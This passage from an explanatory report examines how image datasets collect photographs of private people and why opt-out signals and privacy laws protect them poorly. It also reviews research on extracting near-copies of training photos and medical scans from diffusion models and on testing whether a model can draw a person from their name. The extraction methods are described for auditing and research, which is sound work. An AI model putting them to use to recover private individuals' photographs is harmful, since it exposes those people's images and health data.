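Blocking Common Crawl in robots.txt often comes too late. Many sites began to restrict AI crawlers only in 2023, after their pictures were already in the crawls used to build CommonPool.

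The timing would matter less if programs checked the robots.txt file again before downloading the pictures. Hong and colleagues found that CommonPool's download tool doesn't, and one of its developers said this was for practical reasons. Spawning similarly says that rechecking the file for each of a billion image links would take a great deal of time and computing.

The tool does check for an instruction attached to the individual image. A server can send a picture with a line called an X-Robots-Tag, with values such as "noai" or "noimageai", which the art-sharing site DeviantArt introduced in 2022. By default, CommonPool's tool discards a picture if the tag forbids its use, though the person running the tool can switch this off. In Hong and colleagues' sample, these tags accounted for about 51,000 of the 2.7 million failed downloads. The tool requests the whole image before it acts on the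 tag, so the website still has to send it.

An operator who has banned crawlers from the entire site must therefore repeat the ban on every image for it to work with this tool. DeviantArt does this by default. Other large sites with technical staff can do it too, but Nora's sister probably can't, because many hosting services don't let customers change what the server sends.

Publishers seem to favour robots.txt as an opt-out signal. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a survey of some 500 publishers by a standards body for the news media, found in late 2026 that 41.3% used robots.txt to block Common Crawl's crawler. It also found that 12.6% used it to block img2dataset, the download program that LAION recommends and on which CommonPool's tool is built. But img2dataset does not read robots.txt, unless the program has changed since Hong and colleagues examined it.

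Spawning proposed a file called ai.txt to close this gap. It resembles robots.txt, but download programs are supposed to read it just before they fetch a picture, and an operator can set different rules for images and text. The survey found it on three sites. An operator or photographer can also write an instruction into the image file, so that copies include it. Spawning tested one such format and found that X and Pinterest remove the instruction when somebody posts the picture, and many of the copies are on Pinterest.

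Common Crawl also receives opt-outs as legal letters from publishers. Many users of its archive didn't know about these requests, so Common Crawl (2025) published the full list, but it has since marked the announcement as obsolete. None of these signals would have helped Lapine, who could not set them on somebody else's website. Even if the website's operator had agreed to set them, they could only have stopped later collection.

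### What the law gives people at this stage

The GDPR gives people the right to have their personal data erased and to object to its use. It makes no general exception for information that is already public. Health data, which would include Lapine's photographs, gets extra protection. An organization may use such data if the person has "manifestly" made it public, but Lapine never did. The law relaxes some duties for scientific research, subject to safeguards, but people dispute how far that helps the maker of a public table of links.

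A right to erasure is of limited use if nobody can find the data. Anthropic, which develops language models, says that it doesn't link personal data in its training material to specific individuals. Image datasets have the same problem, because a maintainer who receives only a name needs either the picture's address or a way to search for the face, and searching for faces would mean processing still more personal data. Spawning reported in 2024 that Meta's form asked people to prove that its models had produced their personal information, which doesn't help someone who objects to the collection itself.

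American state laws exclude more information. Hong and colleagues examined California's privacy law, which gives residents a right to deletion but does not count "publicly available" information as personal information. Information is publicly available if a business reasonably believes that the person or widely distributed media lawfully made it public, unless the person had restricted it to a specific audience.

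Lapine's photographs shouldn't qualify as publicly available, since she had restricted them to her doctor's use. But the test depends partly on what the business could reasonably believe, and a company that found them on an open website might say it had no reason to suspect a leak. The snapshot of Nora is a less clear case. She didn't publish it herself, and a family blog is hardly a mass medium, but anyone could see it. Hong and colleagues want lawmakers to narrow the exemption, and cases like these support their argument.

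California's law also applies only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as $25 million in annual revenue, so a nonprofit or academic dataset maker may fall outside it. Oregon's law does not generally exempt nonprofits, but it has a similar exemption for public information.

California residents can file a single deletion request with all registered data brokers, companies that trade in personal information. According to JD Supra's *California’s Deletion Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP) is Live*, brokers have had to act on these requests since August 2026 and must keep a list that prevents them from collecting the same information again. The maker of a free image dataset probably doesn't count as a data broker, but a similar list would be valuable for photographs because a row that a maintainer deletes can return with the next crawl.

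### Whether opt-outs are enough

Supporters of opt-outs argue that no one could ask permission for each of billions of pictures, but a program can check a shared list of opted-out addresses as it downloads them. In *Reflections on the Hamburg Court's Ruling on LAION*, Spawning argues for checking at the time of training, which may be months or years after collection, so that if people change their minds, the next model will reflect their choice.

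The other argument is that maintainers might stop publishing their tables if every photograph of a private person exposed them to a lawsuit. Lapine's search and the audits both depended on published tables, and without those tables people would lose the chance to look for their own photographs. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that audits like theirs could encourage secrecy, but reply that developers already disclose little about their training data.

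Hong and colleagues' main objection is that people must first know they are in a dataset. Lapine found her medical photographs only because she was an artist who had heard of the search site. The two boys in Perth were too young to search. Even people who know about datasets would have to search each one, repeat the search after every release, and find every copy. Hong and colleagues cite the legal scholar Daniel Solove, who has long argued that privacy rules of this kind give people more decisions than anyone can make sensibly.

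*Artists can now opt out* objects to leaving the work of opting out to artists, when DeviantArt alone hosts over 370 million artworks. The essay doesn't blame the artists who built an opt-out tool. It blames developers for profiting from image generators without building the infrastructure that opt-outs need. A central registry could spare people some of the effort, though it would serve copyright holders first. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports that a study for the EU supports such a registry, but also quotes a warning that existing tools have not reliably recognized each other's opt-out signals.

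The argument from scale is convincing for professional artists, who know their own work, have a reason to look for it and can often rely on a platform to register it. It is much weaker for private individuals. Companies can opt out large catalogues, as the 80 million entries in Spawning's registry show, but those entries are almost no help in judging whether someone like Nora can protect a birthday snapshot.

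The argument from openness is stronger, but it supports publishing the table, not waiting for complaints before removing private material. A maintainer can remove passports, patients' photographs and children's full names without being asked, and then publish the table. The maintainer would miss some, as the audits of CommonPool found, and opt-outs would still be useful for those.

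## Testing a model for near-copies of photographs of people

A trained model may still be able to reproduce a photograph after it has been deleted from a website or dataset. To find out, someone has to generate pictures with the model and compare them with the training images. Researchers use the term "extraction" for recovering near-copies from a trained model, whether by prompting it or by inspecting its inner workings. Most of their published tests used early versions of Stable Diffusion, partly because its training images are public, so anyone can check a suspected copy against them.

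### What counts as a near-copy

Nasr and colleagues count a training photograph $x$ as extracted if a procedure that doesn't start from $x$ produces an image $\hat x$ within a fixed distance of it. Without that condition, giving the photograph to the program and getting it back would count as extraction. The distance is the root of the average squared difference between the two images:

$$\ell_2(\hat x,x)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(\hat x_i-x_i)^2}$$

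Here $d$ is the number of colour values in each image, and each value lies between 0 and 1. For Stable Diffusion the researchers set the limit at 0.15. By comparison, saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02.

This definition is deliberately narrow and excludes the recognizable new picture of Barack Obama described earlier. A model can therefore pass a test for near-copies and still draw a recognizable picture of a person from their name. Checking for that requires a different test.

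### The 2023 test of Stable Diffusion and Imagen

Nasr and colleagues looked for matches among generated images so that their test would work without seeing the training photographs. Given an ordinary prompt, a model produces a different image from each random start. If many starts lead to the same image, the model has probably retained a training image. The researchers generated 500 images from each of the captions of the 350,000 most-duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training set, 175 million in all. They flagged a caption when at least ten of its 500 images were nearly identical.

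Kim, Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Diffusion Models Memorize*, explain why the random start can matter so little. At each step, the program usually makes two predictions of the finished picture, one with the caption and one without, and exaggerates the difference between them by a factor $g$ greater than 1. At the first step it has only noise to work from, so the prediction without the caption is close to $\mu$, the average of all training images. But if the network's loss on a photograph $x^*$ and its caption is low enough, the prediction with the caption is already close to $x^*$. The combined prediction is then roughly

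$$\mu+g\,(x^*-\mu)$$

The starting noise does not appear in this expression, so the image moves in the same direction whatever noise it starts from. As the unfinished image starts to resemble $x^*$, even the prediction without the caption can move towards $x^*$. Once both predictions equal $x^*$, there is no difference left to amplify, and the program outputs the photograph. The derivation assumes a network that makes the best possible predictions, which real networks only approximate.

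The test found 94 images within the 0.15 limit. The researchers also checked the 1,000 most suspicious results by hand and found 13 near-copies that the distance rule had missed. The published version of the paper gives the total as 107, but an earlier version gave 109, apparently because of an addition error, and later papers still repeat that figure. Only about one caption in 3,300 led to a near-copy, although these were the captions most likely to do so.

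Of the extracted images, 58%, or roughly sixty, were photographs with a recognizable person as the main subject. Products for sale made up 17%, and logos and posters 14%. Portraits probably make up so much of the total because newspapers and booksellers reuse the same one many times, with a name in the caption that few other pictures share.

The researchers chose to picture only public figures in the paper. They classified the extracted images by subject, not by how well known the person was, so the paper doesn't show how many of the sixty were private individuals. Searching heavily duplicated images favours public figures, but a private person whose picture was once widely published in the news could also be among the sixty.

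The researchers repeated the test on Imagen, Google's larger model, with the captions of its 1,000 most-duplicated training images, and 23 of them produced near-copies. They did not show the near-copies because part of Imagen's training data isn't public. They also concluded that Imagen copies at a much higher rate than Stable Diffusion, but the two rates aren't comparable, because the Stable Diffusion test used 350,000 captions, and the top 1,000 of those would presumably have produced near-copies more often than the rest.

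Nasr and colleagues compared Imagen and Stable Diffusion more fairly by searching for unusual images. They measured how far each training image's CLIP embedding lay from its 1,000 nearest neighbours, then tried to extract the most isolated images. Imagen reproduced 3 of 500, each of which appeared only once in its training data. Stable Diffusion reproduced none of 10,000. They attribute the difference to Imagen's greater capacity and its longer training on a smaller dataset.

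For private individuals, I think those three images matter more than the 107, since most family snapshots appear only once or a few times in the training data. They show that a model can reproduce a picture that occurs there only once. The researchers didn't try to extract ordinary pictures that occur only once, so the results don't show that unusual pictures are more likely to be reproduced than ordinary ones.

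### Small collections of faces and patient scans

Copying is far more common in models trained on thousands of pictures than in those trained on billions. In *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026) trained models on parts of CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. With 1,000 training images, 98% of the pictures the model eventually generated were copies, compared with 29.2% with 10,000 images.

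The length of training also affects copying. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025) describes models trained on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale CelebA faces. The training time before copying began grew roughly in proportion to the number of faces, while the time needed to learn to draw decent faces hardly changed. A developer with a large collection therefore has a long period in which to stop training safely. This probably also helps explain why Stable Diffusion copies so few of the images that occur only once in its training data.

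Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues also examined which faces a model copies first. They estimated how typical each CelebA picture was from its 40 labels, such as "bald" or "wearing lipstick". On average, the models reproduced typical faces earlier in training than unusual ones, contrary to the common view that models copy outliers first. The researchers think that a network first retains features common to many pictures, so it has little left to learn about a face made up of them. The finding means that people can't count on an unremarkable appearance to protect them.

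Medical images provide some evidence for the older view. *Generating multi-pathological and multi-modal images and labels for brain MRI* describes a model that generates a map of the brain's tissues, then turns it into a scan. The researchers compared the generated maps with the closest ones in the training data and judged that they were not copies. But the tumours resembled training examples more than the healthy anatomy did, perhaps because each tumour has a distinctive shape and position. The researchers acknowledged that the criteria for copying are subjective and not standardized.

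In *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data* (2024), Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues tested models on four collections of scans. They generated as many scans as each training set contained and compared them with the training scans, using embeddings that still match when a scan is flipped or slightly rotated. They counted a generated scan as a copy if it was closer to a training scan than 95% of real scans held back from training were to their nearest training scans. The ranges below cover two model designs.

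| Scans | Number in training | Training scans copied | Generated scans that were copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart arteries (CT) | 242 | 41–44% | 83–92% |
| Knees (MRI) | 904 | 40–48% | 76–87% |
| Brains (MRI) | 1,000 | 25–31% | 37–51% |
| X-rays | 10,000 | 33% | 55% |

On average, the models copied 37.2% of the training scans, and 68.7% of their output consisted of copies. Some of these were false alarms. The same check flagged 5.9% of X-rays that the model had never trained on. Two experts looked at 50 of the flagged X-ray copies, and each rejected 6. One expert considered only 6 of the 50 to be exact apart from changes such as rotation or contrast, and the other considered only 13 to be. The rest differed in small structures such as blood vessels.

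These medical-image models don't use captions, so they produce copies without anyone entering a patient's name. An X-ray doesn't show a face, but Dar and colleagues warn that a copy can be traced back to the patient. Hospitals hope to share generated scans because the scans aren't supposed to belong to any real patient.

Adding more patients to the training data can lower each patient's risk of having an X-ray copied while increasing the number of patients exposed. When the researchers expanded the collection from 5,000 to 20,000 X-rays and showed the model each picture equally often, the share copied fell from over half to 17.7%, but the number copied rose from about 2,700 to 3,500. Randomly flipping and rotating the pictures during training worked better. It reduced the share copied from a collection of 10,000 X-rays from 33% to 6%, although it blurred some details.

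Collections of artificial faces have a similar problem. Developers of face recognition software use them to avoid training on photographs of real people. *Unveiling Synthetic Faces* (2024) compared six such collections with the photographs used to train the models that generated them, and found images in each that revealed information about the faces in those photographs.

### Ordinary prompts that return a real person

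Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni (2026), in *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts*, found that Stable Diffusion 1.4, a version from 2022, could return a real person's face for the prompt "blue Unisex T-Shirt". Someone who enters that prompt, unlike someone who enters "Ann Graham Lotz", isn't asking for a picture of a particular person.

This happens because of how online shops make their pictures. A print-on-demand company photographs a person once in a plain T-shirt, then uses software to paste thousands of different designs onto the shirt. Shops across the web display the results, so the training data contains many pictures with the same face, pose and background but different shirt designs and captions. A search for duplicates may miss them because no two are identical. The image generator retains the part that never changes, which researchers call a template, and fills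 in the rest.

Yarkoni and colleagues found templates without the training data. They collected 108 product names from archived shop pages, added words such as "Floral" or "Galaxy", and generated 11,400 images. Software masked the part of each image that would carry the design and looked for matches in the rest. The researchers then searched the web for the originals. They identified 67 templates, which came from prompts using 43 of the 108 product names. Most showed household goods or similar items, but several showed people, and the researchers could identify one of them by name.

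The people in these templates are hard to classify as either public figures or private individuals, because they aren't publicly known but copies of their photographs are widespread. They were paid to appear in shop pictures, and presumably did not expect to appear in images generated by strangers, who may think the faces are invented.

To see whether this happens in everyday use, the researchers tested 35 short prompts containing such product names, taken from collections of prompts that users had entered. Fifteen produced copied templates. This proportion doesn't apply to prompts in general, because such product names appeared in only 818 of the 1.8 million prompts in the Stable Diffusion collection.

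Some copies can appear without a prompt. Sharma and Martiniani (2026), in *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*, added a large amount of noise to an image, had Stable Diffusion 1.4 remove it without a caption, and repeated this thousands of times. The image changed each round until it settled on a scene that kept coming back, sometimes for more than 2,000 rounds. Two of these scenes were living rooms that online shops use to display different artworks. The method doesn't count copied photographs, but it could lead an auditor to images whose captions nobody has thought to try.

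### Newer models

Yarkoni and colleagues also tried their prompts on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, FLUX Schnell and Midjourney 6.1, all released in 2024. Each produced some recognizable templates, though fewer than the older models. Stable Diffusion 3.5 no longer reproduced the picture from one beach towel advertisement, but still drew a person in the same pose. The researchers mostly used product names that had worked on Stable Diffusion 1.4, so they could easily have missed templates found only in the newer models.

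Researchers mostly test older models. Di, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models*, explain that no collection of known copied images exists for any model newer than Stable Diffusion 1.4, which has a standard list of 500 captions. In November 2026, Mei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MGE*, were still testing a new extraction method on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and on models trained on small collections of tiny pictures. At some of the denoising steps, their method estimates whether the emerging picture belongs to the training set and steers towards pictures that do. It recovered hundreds of training images within 131,072 attempts, but it requires access to the network, which companies such as Midjourney don't give.

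Results for diffusion models may not apply to other designs. *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models* (2025) found that generators that build a picture as a sequence of pieces leak more of their training data than diffusion models do. The tested models were trained on ImageNet, a research collection of labelled pictures.

None of these studies tested the image generators in ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok. The companies that make these generators could run a better test than any outsider because they have the training captions and photographs. They could compare each generated image directly with the training photograph instead of looking for agreement among generated images.

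### False matches and missed faces

A small distance between two pictures doesn't always mean that one is a copy. Nasr and colleagues discovered this when they tested models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures of animals and vehicles. With a limit of 0.05, nearly all the apparent copies were blue skies or green landscapes. Portraits can cause the same trouble. Suppose two strangers have passport photographs in which 70% of the picture is the same white wall, and the remaining 30% differs by 0.25. The distance between the photographs is

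$$\sqrt{0.3\times 0.25^2}\approx 0.14$$

This is within the limit of 0.15, so the rule would treat one stranger's photograph as a copy of the other's.

For CIFAR-10, the researchers checked whether the nearest training image was unusually close compared with the next nearest ones. A generated picture 0.07 away from one training image and more than 0.2 away from almost all others is probably a copy. A blue sky 0.06 away from one training image may not be, because it is about as close to many others. Applying this rule to about a million images generated by 16 models, they found copies of 1,280 training images, or 2.5% of the collection.

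Tests that compare faces need a similar check, since some strangers look alike. *Not All Similarity Is Leakage* (2026) describes comparing similarity scores between real and generated faces with those between different real people. If a generated face resembles a training face no more than two strangers resemble each other, the resemblance is weak evidence of copying.

Missed copies are the more serious problem for private individuals. The 2023 test tried only about 0.2% of the captions in Stable Diffusion's training set, all of them from heavily duplicated images. Nobody is likely to have tried a caption like "Nora Feldhaus blowing out her birthday candles". The lack of known near-copies of family snapshots is therefore partly due to which captions people have tested.

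Testing a single caption takes little computing, however. If Nora knows hers, she or someone helping her can generate 500 images from it and compare them with the snapshot. If none match, the model probably returns the snapshot in fewer than about 0.6% of attempts, going by the usual 95% bound. This applies only to that model and that exact caption. Looking for ten matching images, as in the 2023 test, would be less sensitive, because a model that returned the snapshot once in a hundred attempts would produce only about five copies among the 500. Yarkoni and colleagues found some copied images that appeared only once.

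A comparison of whole images will also miss a copied face in a changed scene. Imagine that a model reproduces Nora's face exactly, that the face takes up 5% of the picture, and that everything else differs from the snapshot by 0.3. The distance is then

$$\sqrt{0.95\times 0.3^2}\approx 0.29$$

Copying the face has reduced the distance only from 0.30 to 0.29, which is nowhere near the limit.

Di and colleagues developed a partial remedy, software that separates each picture's foreground from its background and compares each part separately. It can therefore detect a copied person in front of a new background. It found copied foregrounds even in models that other researchers had altered to prevent copying. But it compares pictures point by point, so it could still miss a face that the model has moved or made smaller.

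The shop templates include harder cases. Yarkoni and colleagues show one generated picture with a tattoo from one real photograph and hair from another. They tried an existing detector for partly copied images on the templates, but nearly half of its alarms were false, and it missed more than a quarter of the copies. They ended up judging the pictures by eye and had 70 volunteers check their judgment on a selection.

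Comparing face embeddings would find Nora's face wherever it appeared in the picture. But it would also match a new likeness of her, so a match would not prove that the model had copied a photograph.

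## Testing whether a model can draw a person from their name alone

To check whether a model has learned what somebody looks like, a tester enters the person's name in prompts that differ from the training captions, such as "Close-up headshot of Nora Feldhaus", and looks at whether the images resemble the person. A model that has learned nothing about the person will still draw a face, making up one that fits the sex, age and ethnicity the name suggests, so the tester has to distinguish a likeness from an invented face.

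### How many photographs a model needs

In principle, an experiment could show how many photographs of a person it takes. A developer would train the same model repeatedly, each time with more photographs of that person, until the person became recognizable. Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, call this number the imitation threshold. If $M_n$ is the model trained on $n$ photographs of the person, the threshold is

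$$n^*=\min\{n:\ \text{the person is recognizable in images that } M_n \text{ draws from the name}\}$$

Even an efficient search for $n^*$ would cost about $10 million for someone with up to 100,000 photographs, so the researchers instead compared different people within the same trained model. They chose 400 celebrities and 400 politicians. The number of photographs of each person in the training data ranged from zero to about 360,000, for Donald Trump.

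The researchers counted a person's photographs by searching the captions for the name and then checking the faces, because only about 60% of the images whose captions mentioned a person showed that person. They compared each face's embedding with those of up to ten hand-verified reference photographs of the person, and accepted the face if its cosine similarity to any of them exceeded 0.46.

They then generated 200 images from each of five prompts, or 1,000 images per person. The resemblance score was the average similarity between the generated faces and the ten training photographs most like them. They used only ten because a model often learns just one version of a person's face. For instance, Stable Diffusion drew Samuel L. Jackson as bald and middle-aged, although his training photographs vary in age, hair and beard.

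Finally, they sorted the people by number of photographs, used a change-point search to find where the average score shifted, and took the first shift as the threshold. *How Many Images Does It Take?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the study, revised all the figures upwards and added an older model.

| Model | Celebrities, 2024 | Celebrities, 2025 | Politicians, 2024 | Politicians, 2025 |
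|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | 364 | 399 | 234 | 284 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 364 | 371 | 234 | 302 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 527 | 617 | 369 | 385 |
| Latent diffusion model trained on LAION-400M | – | 626 | – | 449 |

The newer figures are averages over 1,000 random subsets of the people, which may explain part of the change. The later version gives two margins of error for the figure of 399, ±3 and ±85. The smaller one seems to reflect only the uncertainty in the average over the subsets, since $85/\sqrt{1000}\approx 3$. The larger one is the better guide to the threshold, which it puts between about 310 and 480 photographs.

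Fifteen volunteers also rated images of 40 celebrities, half of them below the threshold and half above. Their judgment of whether the model had captured a celebrity agreed with the threshold for 33 of the 40 (82.5%). Guessing would have got about half right, so the threshold is informative, but it misclassified seven celebrities.

### Aliases and group photographs

For privacy, the worrying exceptions are people the model can draw even though they appear to have few photographs. The actress Thandiwe Newton appeared to have only 172, yet her resemblance score was 0.26, while celebrities with similar counts scored 0.01 and 0.04. Another 12,177 photographs had captions that spelled her name "Thandie Newton". Verma and colleagues found that most such exceptions had a second name. Anyone checking a private individual's count should therefore also search for nicknames, maiden names and misspellings.

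Other people had many photographs but a low score. Cacee Cobb, an American television personality, appeared in 706 photographs but was alone in only six. When several people share a picture, the model presumably has trouble matching the name to the right face. Group photographs explained about a fifth of these exceptions. They may also explain why politicians have lower thresholds than celebrities, since politicians appeared alone in about twice as many photographs. A model probably learns less about a person from the group pictures on a family blog than it would from the same number of portraits.

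The counts also leave out about a quarter of the images, because their links were dead. If the losses were spread evenly, a count of 399 would correspond to about 540 at the time of training.

The counts also leave out photographs whose captions don't name the person. Verma and colleagues looked for ten very famous people in 100,000 random training images and matched 120 faces to them, but only six of the captions gave the person's name. Abraham Lincoln, the person missed most often, was in 0.051% of the images. They considered this too few to matter, but across the whole dataset it would be over a million pictures, compared with the roughly 71,000 they had counted for him. Some of the matches may be wrong, and a picture without a name presumably does little to connect the name with the face. The threshold is best understood as a number of captioned photographs that name the person, so a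 snapshot labelled "my sister's birthday" would hardly count towards it.

### Whether there is a sharp threshold

Comparing different people works only if they are interchangeable, so that the score of a politician with 300 photographs shows what another politician would have scored with 300. The researchers checked this by comparing people with nearly equal numbers of photographs, and the differences in their scores averaged almost zero. This is weak evidence, because even large differences can average to zero when some are positive and others negative.

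The method also assumes that every photograph contributes equally to what the model learns. To test this, Verma and colleagues trained a model on each of 20 random selections of 400 photographs of the same person and got similar scores each time. But random selections of that size would resemble each other even if the model learned mostly from a few good portraits, and Cacee Cobb's case suggests that portraits do contribute more.

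In the most convincing check, the researchers found ten politicians who had become prominent only after the release of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and trained the model further on photographs of them, mixed with 10,000 random images from its original training data. The average resemblance score rose from 0.07 with 50 photographs of a politician to 0.16 with 100, 0.21 with 200, 0.26 with 250 and 0.36 with 700.

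The researchers set the success mark at 0.26, the average score of politicians above the threshold in the original model. Reaching it took 250 photographs of a politician, close to the 234 estimated for the same model by comparing different people. The experiment supports the estimate's rough size, but the close match may be partly luck, since a few hundred pictures are a far larger share of this small training set than of one with 2.3 billion.

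The scores also rose gradually, with no jump at 250. At 100 photographs, they had already risen more than halfway to the mark. A developer who kept everybody just below the threshold would therefore leave some people partly recognizable. The first version of the study recommends erring toward a lower threshold when the aim is to protect privacy.

### Testing without a photograph of the person

In *NAMESAKES*, Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) developed a test that requires neither access to the training data, as counting photographs does, nor pictures of the person, as comparing faces does. They took the names of 1,269 people from English Wikipedia, ranging from the singer Shakira to people whose pages have very few readers. For each name they made up a similar one, such as "Jolie Fuster" for the actress Jodie Foster. They gave all the names to two versions of Stable Diffusion XL,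 a later and larger model in the Stable Diffusion series, and two versions of Flux.1, a model by Black Forest Labs.

The test generates four images per name and measures how much the faces differ from each other. If $e_1,\dots,e_k$ are the face embeddings, scaled to length 1, and $\bar e$ is their average, the dispersion is the average squared distance from $\bar e$:

$$\delta=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lVert e_i-\bar e\rVert^2$$

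Because all the embeddings have length 1, this can also be written in terms of $\bar s$, the average cosine similarity between two of the faces:

$$\delta=\frac{k-1}{k}\,(1-\bar s)$$

Four identical faces have a dispersion of 0, and four faces with nothing in common have a dispersion of 0.75. The made-up names averaged 0.58 in the standard version of Stable Diffusion XL.

The faces vary because an unfamiliar name gives the model little information about the person's appearance. A model trained on many captioned photographs of Jodie Foster produces much the same features from any random start when given her name. The name "Jolie Fuster" suggests little more than a woman, perhaps of a certain background. Many faces fit that description, and the random start determines which one appears. The 2023 test for near-copies used the same principle but compared whole pictures rather than faces.

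Some models draw similar faces whatever the name, so low dispersion can be misleading. Alper and colleagues therefore added a second measure, which compares the average face for a name with those for all the other names. Models tend to draw nearly the same default face for unfamiliar names with similar associations, so a face that closely matches another name's is probably made up.

To see how well the test worked, the researchers compared the generated faces with each person's Wikipedia photograph. The two measures together explained 58% of the variation in resemblance in the standard version of Stable Diffusion XL, and between 33% and 44% in the other three models. The Flux models also reproduced people's faces less faithfully. Users have speculated that the developer rewrote the captions or removed names from them.

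Better-known people were more likely to be recognizable. Fame, measured by views of a person's Wikipedia page, had a correlation with resemblance of 0.36 to 0.53, depending on the model, so it accounts for only 13% to 28% of the variation. One reason may be that the page views date from 2026 and the models from 2023 and 2024, so some people became famous too late to be in the training data.

The researchers also measured how well the test could tell real names from the made-up ones, using the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen real name above a randomly chosen made-up one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The score was between 0.77 and 0.86 for all names, but between 0.41 and 0.56 for the least famous tenth, so the models seem to have treated these people much like invented ones. The less famous half as a whole still scored between 0.64 and 0.76 across the four models,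 so the models had evidently learned the faces of some people whom few Wikipedia readers look up.

The test is less reliable for some groups. The software's resemblance ratings had a correlation of 0.74 with volunteers' ratings for White people, but only 0.44 for Black people and 0.36 for Asian people, so an auditor who trusted the software would probably make more mistakes about Black and Asian people. Alper and colleagues advise against using the test as conclusive evidence about a single name, although a private individual would want to use it that way.

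### From public figures to private individuals

A private person with a dozen captioned photographs is far below even the lowest estimated threshold, 234. If the results carry over, the models in these studies should draw an invented face for most private people's names.

Although the subjects were public figures, the evidence extends to people with very few photographs. More than 60 of the 400 celebrities had fewer than 25 photographs in the training data of Stable Diffusion 1.1, and their resemblance scores were close to 0. One of them, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, had 14 and is known mainly as the mother of the actor Tom Cruise. The results for the least famous people on Wikipedia are consistent with this.

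Still, averages can hide exceptions. The least famous tenth of the Wikipedia names has only about 127 people, and a model could have learned two or three of their faces without much effect on the group's result. A model trained on photographs of millions of private people could have learned many faces even if such exceptions are rare.

Some private people also have more photographs online than one might expect. A child whose parents post one captioned portrait a week on their blog would have 234 after four and a half years, without becoming a public figure in any ordinary sense. LAION-5B includes children's pictures from such blogs, but nobody has counted how many there are of each child.

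A model can also learn to match a face with a name long before it can draw the face. *Does CLIP Know My Face?* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, 2022) tested CLIP models, which score how well a picture and a text fit together. The researchers gave a model up to 30 photographs of an actor and had it choose among 1,000 names for each one, repeating this with 21 prompt wordings. If, with at least one wording, the model chose the correct name for most of the photographs, they concluded that the actor had been in the training data.

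The test worked for three in five actors when 25 to 50 photographs of each were among 400 million training images. In models trained on only 2.8 million images, it worked for about two in three people with ten photographs each, and for 24.9% of those with one. The false alarm rate averaged under 1.8%.

These results don't contradict the higher thresholds, because choosing a name from a list is much easier than drawing a face, and a single picture makes up a much larger share of 2.8 million images than of billions. They do show that a model can learn something about a person from a dozen photographs. CLIP's text encoder, which turns a prompt into numbers, is also a component of the early Stable Diffusion models. OpenAI trained it on a private collection of about 400 million pictures, so it may have learned something about a person from photographs that aren't included in the LAION counts.

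None of the three groups tested private individuals. Hintersdorf and colleagues explain that they wanted to respect people's privacy and needed many photographs of each person. Both are good reasons, but the studies therefore provide no direct evidence about the people with the strongest claim to protection. Researchers could gather that evidence by recruiting volunteers who supply their own photographs and agree to a search of the training data for their names.

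### Rare names, shared names and chance resemblance

A rare name alone doesn't seem to be enough for a model to learn a person's face. The celebrities with low counts included Boman Martinez-Reid, with four photographs, and Keyla Monterroso Mejia, with six, and the scores at that end of the list were close to 0. A rare name might still help, because if only one Nora Feldhaus appears in the training data, every face that goes with the name is hers.

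The test can also mislead when people share a name. A private individual called Michael Jordan could enter his name and get consistent faces, all of them the basketball player's. This would correctly show that the model has learned a face for the name, but not whether it has learned his. If many similarly prominent people share a name, the model gets contradictory examples and may not learn a consistent face for any of them. Alper and colleagues acknowledge that they did not account for shared names. Counting captions that contain a shared name can also be misleading unless someone checks the faces, as Verma's team did.

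A fabricated face can also resemble a real person by accident. If face recognition software confuses two strangers once in a million comparisons, it would match a single invented face to about 8,000 of the world's eight billion people. So someone who recognizes themselves in a picture of "a woman at a birthday party" has very little reason to suspect that the model has learned their face.

A resemblance that appears when somebody enters the person's name is more suspicious, but the name may simply have narrowed down the sex, age and ethnicity. Nora could check this by borrowing the idea of made-up names. She would generate a few hundred faces for her own name and as many for each of several similar names, such as "Nona Feldhahn", and compare them all with photographs of herself. If the faces for her own name resemble her no more than the others do, the likeness is probably accidental. This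 would be a more direct check than measuring dispersion because it uses photographs of her.

### Many photographs of one person, or many copies of one photograph

An imitation threshold concerns only one of the two ways training data can expose someone. In this case, a model trains on many different photographs of a person, learns what the photographs have in common, and can then draw that person in new scenes. This mostly affects public figures.

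On the other route, the model trains on many copies of one photograph and reproduces it almost exactly, as Stable Diffusion did with the portrait of Ann Graham Lotz. This can happen to people who aren't well known. Suppose three hundred news sites publish the same snapshot of Nora, an accident victim, with her name under it. A dozen other photographs of her would be too few for the model to learn her likeness, but it might reproduce the snapshot for anyone who enters the caption. Here a rare name probably increases the risk, because few other pictures have the same words in their captions.

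The published thresholds don't cleanly separate the two routes. The counting procedure Verma and colleagues describe has no step for removing duplicates, so a portrait at ten web addresses could count as ten photographs. Some people with a count of 400 may have far fewer different photographs. An auditor who finds 300 images of a private individual should check how many are copies before deciding which kind of exposure to test for.

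Dispersion doesn't separate the routes either. Four near-copies of the snapshot would have a dispersion close to 0 because they show the same face, and so would four new pictures of a celebrity. If the clothes, pose and background also stay the same, the model has probably copied a photograph. A tester can also ask for the person in an unlikely setting, such as on horseback or in a spacesuit. A model that has learned the face can usually place it there, whereas one that has retained only the snapshot is more likely to reproduce the birthday scene or draw a stranger.

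Testing the name alone can miss a near-copy of a training photograph, because the model may produce it only when the prompt includes most of the original caption. For a private person whose picture has spread widely, testing its captions is more important than testing the name.

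## Removing duplicate images before training

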